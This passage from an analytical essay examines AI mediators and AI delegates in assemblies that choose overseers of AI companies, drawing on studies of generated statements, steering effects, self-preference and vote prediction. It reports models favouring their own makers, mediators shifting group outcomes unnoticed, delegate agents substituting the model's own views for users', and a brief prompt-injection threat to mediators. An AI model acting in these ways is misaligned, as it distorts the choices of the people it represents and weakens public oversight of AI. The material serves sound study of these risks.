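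Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They collected opinions from 100 US residents, produced five statements, and asked a fresh sample of 100 to judge them. Of these, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

Real models do not search perfectly, and Boehmer and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. For example, suppose a statement needs 20 supporters to earn a place, and the model's only error is that it finds statements with 80% as many supporters as the best one available. Twenty people who agree might then get a statement with only 16 supporters, so a group needs 25 people to be sure of a place. Boehmer and colleagues tested their version with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on drug reviews and on proposals for improving a city, and it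 produced more proportional slates than four simpler methods. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) is less optimistic, and argues that language models are weak at predicting what people would think of new statements, especially on contested topics, where the method would be most useful.

When the method works, it avoids the problem of a shortened candidate list. If someone deletes the statement that overseers should be able to stop a training run, the model can write it again in the next round. But a model can't add qualified people who are willing to serve, so a developer can still shorten a list of human candidates.

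The method also depends on who supplies the model. A model that never writes statements in favour of stopping training runs would have the same effect as a vetting panel that removes c1 and c2, but it would be harder to notice because nobody would see a name being removed.

Generated statements could still help with the candidate list. The assembly could use them to write five short descriptions of the overseers its members want, and an independent body could look for several people who fit each one. The twenty would have their own description, and an auditor could check whether anyone on the ballot matched it. This is also a fairly cautious use of the technology. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that AI summaries of public opinion should guide decisions and never bind anyone, and here the members would still cast the deciding votes.

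### Mediators that steer

A mediator can change what a group decides without making its members agree more. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people in groups of three hold five-minute text chats about how to divide real money between charities. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, some discussions had an AI mediator that summarised, some had one that followed a list of principles for good discussion, and some had none.

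Neither mediator significantly increased agreement, but some charities' share of the money changed by up to 5.5 percentage points when a mediator was present. Participants preferred the discussions with a mediator, mainly because they felt more included, although the measures of who took part did not improve. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the mediators shifted the money.

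The figure of 5.5 points is the largest of several from an exploratory analysis, so the typical effect is probably smaller, and it measures shares of money rather than votes. Still, a shift of similar size could change who sits on the board. If six of the twenty members who favour c1 and c2 moved to the a-camp, PAV would give c1's seat to b2, by 15 points to 14. Organisers would not detect such a shift with a satisfaction survey, since the members might well be happier than before, but they could detect it by running some of the discussion groups without the mediator and comparing the ballots.

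An AI mediator built by the company under oversight might steer an assembly in that company's favour even if nobody intended it to. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to sort good and bad words between their own name and a competitor's. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of answers on average. In other tests, models favoured the companies that made them and those companies' chief executives. The effect also appeared when models evaluated job candidates, which is close to what an AI adviser would do for an assembly choosing overseers.

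The bias depended on the identity that the researchers assigned to the model. GPT-4o showed no preference when they used it through OpenAI's API without telling it its name. The preference returned when they told it that it was ChatGPT, and reversed when they told it that it was a competitor's model. Hiding a model's maker from it might therefore help, although a newer model may recognise itself anyway. Telling the models to be neutral is less promising, since it left Gemini's bias unchanged.

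The experiments used last year's models and measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone believed it. Using a competitor's model instead may introduce bias against the company. No leading company's model is a neutral choice for a board that oversees the whole industry. Organisers could have two competing models summarise the same interviews with candidates and give members both versions, with the differences marked.

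A single participant can also try to manipulate a mediator through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in ordinary text, such as a submitted opinion. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated these attacks with data from a British deliberation experiment and found that their success depended on the balance of opinion and on the attacker's rhetoric. A planted member of a hundred-person assembly has only one vote, but could influence what all the others read if the mediator followed the hidden instructions. Publishing the submitted opinions alongside the summary would make such an attack easier to detect.

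### Habermolt

Unlike AI mediators, which leave the voting to people, AI delegates can vote on their users' behalf. Habermolt, a public website, shows how delegates behave when their users are mostly absent. Each user's AI agent interviews the user and keeps notes. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for the user and rank statements under the Schulze method. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*).

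The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were. They converted each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| On its own, from its notes | 0.745 | 766 |
| On its own, with the agent running outside the site | 0.747 | 107 |
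| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Almost all the agents had substantial notes about their users, but those with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more similar.

The interview figure rests on only 33 opinions, from users who chose to take part in a particular discussion and may already have had more distinctive views. Low and colleagues also warn that variety is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, since people may really agree. They suspect that the model's own view of a topic replaces the user's, but they cannot tell from their data which step is responsible. The agents running outside the site probably used a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as alike.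 If that pattern holds, using delegates built on several companies' models would protect an assembly less than one would hope.

Users could correct anything their agents wrote, and the site emailed them an action to review every week. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. Giving people the option to check their agents' work is therefore a poor substitute for requiring each person to approve the final ballot.

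### How accurate delegates are

An agent that writes in a familiar style might still vote correctly, and some studies test this by comparing AI predictions with people's actual answers. In the most encouraging one, from Brazil, Gudiño-Rosero used an experiment in which volunteers repeatedly chose between two of 67 policies taken from the programmes of the presidential candidates Lula and Bolsonaro. Six language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than a baseline in which people always favour their own side's policies, so the models had evidently learned something about the volunteers beyond their party.

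Giving a model more detail about a person does not always make it better at predicting their answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", models that imitate particular people using extensive data about them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, models given only a person's demographic traits scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's, so twins may misrepresent people with unusual opinions.

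Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, examined how AI models' errors in predicting votes differ between groups of voters. They had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, predict individual votes in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 from voters' profiles. In 2020 both models got about 85% of votes right, and their overall totals were within about three points of the voters' own reports. But they overestimated Democratic support among Native American voters by almost 14 points, a rough estimate because that group had only 89 people. Errors for larger groups were more consistent. Claude underestimated Democratic support among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points in every election, and it predicted a gap between men and women about three times as large as the actual one.

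Asking Claude repeatedly did not help, because it gave the same answer in all five attempts for more than 99% of voters. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community increased the error. For Native American voters in 2020, Claude's error rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest gender error by 42% for Claude, and leaving education out reduced the largest education error by 64%. But leaving race out raised the average error for racial groups by about 40%. Designers evidently cannot work out by reasoning alone what a delegate should know about its owner, so they would have to test different profiles against real votes.

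Delegates could also do something more ambitious than copy their owners. In political theory, a delegate votes as constituents would, while a trustee votes for what seems best for them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, prompted four models in both ways to vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As trustees, the models estimated the short-term and long-term benefits of each policy to the voter. On contested issues, when the long term had a heavy weight, the votes moved towards whatever the model favoured when it had no voter to represent:

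| Model | Votes matching the model's default, as delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |

Trustee prompting raised support for more immigration from 59% to 92%. The voters were invented, so there are no real ballots to show whether delegate or trustee prompting came closer to the truth. Trustee prompting looked better where experts broadly agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, in line with the expert view. But experts disagree about how much risk from AI is acceptable, and on such questions a trustee would mostly add the model's opinion to the count. An assembly that used AI to fill in ballots should therefore insist on delegates in the strict sense.

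### What shared errors do to a proportional count

Accuracy figures can miss this danger, because the result under a proportional rule depends on which ballots are wrong as well as how many. Suppose five a-candidates stand and an AI delegate votes for each of the 100 members. Some share of the delegates in every camp ignore their members' preferences and cast the model's default ballot, which approves all five a-candidates. These ballots replace real ones, unlike the extra copies considered earlier, so the quota stays at 20.

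| Delegates casting the default ballot | Ballots for a, b and c | Seats the axioms guarantee a, b and c | Seats under PAV | Correct ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50, 30, 20 | 2, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 55, 27, 18 | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 1 | 95% |
| 30% | 65, 21, 14 | 3, 1, 0 | 4, 1, 0 | 85% |
| 40% | 70, 18, 12 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 1, 0 | 80% |
| 60% | 80, 12, 8 | 4, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 | 70% |

Delegates that are right 85% of the time, about as often as the models in Qi and colleagues' study, can therefore deprive the twenty of their only seat. Members of the a-camp notice nothing, because the default ballot is the one they wanted. All the errors are in the ballots of the other fifty members, and each error benefits the same candidates.

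Suppose instead that the faulty 30% of delegates each copy the ballot of a randomly chosen member. Only about 81% of ballots would then be correct, but the totals would on average remain 50, 30 and 20, because errors in one direction offset errors in another. These delegates would be less accurate but would elect a fairer board, so an organiser who compared the two systems only by accuracy could choose the wrong one.

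The default ballot might even favour a candidate whom no member wants. If 20% of the delegates in each camp approved only that candidate, they would together make up a full quota, and a proportional rule would have to elect the candidate. Under simple majority voting, 20 mistaken ballots out of 100 would rarely elect anyone. The proportional rule protects real minorities better, but it gives the same protection to a group of delegates who made the same mistake.

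It is not known how often delegates would fall back on a default when choosing overseers. In the trustee experiment, GPT-4o's votes moved 20 points towards its default, which gives a rough idea of what is possible. In the study of US voters, the models instead exaggerated differences between groups, which could also hurt a minority. If people who distrust AI companies are a fifth of every age group and both sexes, a delegate that relies on labels like age and sex will tend to give them the most common ballot in their group, and their own views won't be counted.

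### An experiment on choosing overseers

None of the experiments described here had people elect a board. The delegates in Qi and colleagues' study voted for presidents, but they chose between two famous candidates from two parties. AI could have a larger effect when assembly members choose five overseers from a list of strangers, because they would have few opinions of their own about the candidates.

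Testing AI delegates would be fairly cheap, since each member serves as their own comparison. An assembly of 100 could elect a real but modest panel, such as one that awards a city's technology grants, from a fixed list of a dozen willing candidates. Before the hearings, an AI system would interview each member and fill in an approval ballot for them. Members would fill in their own ballots before and after deliberating, without seeing the delegate's. Only the members' second ballots would count.

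Researchers would then run PAV on all three sets of ballots and report how many seats differ, whether any camp large enough for a seat lost it, and whether the mistakes favour the same candidates. Repeating the interviews with other companies' models would show whether the defaults differ. The first human ballots matter because a delegate might predict members' views well on the day of the interview but miss how the hearings changed their minds. Fulay and colleagues' plan for fund shareholders leaves open whether AI representatives could reproduce the result of a real deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which compares a simulation with an actual deliberative poll, gives some reason for doubt, because a simulated group can match the population's demographics and still get its opinions wrong.

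Testing mediators would cost more. Some groups would have a human facilitator and others an AI mediator. Because the bias that Lehr and colleagues found depends on the name a model is given, researchers could pick a company at random and tell the mediator that this company had made it. If the company's former employees then did better in the vote, the name would be the likely cause. This part should use invented candidates, since it would be wrong to deprive real people of a seat, although members might then take the choice less seriously.

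The main difficulty is the number of participants needed. An experiment needs about 1,300 people in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in a candidate's approval from 50% to 55.5%. That is 13 assemblies of 100 for each type of mediator, and more in practice, because members of the same assembly influence one another. Starting with online groups of ten or twenty would cost less.
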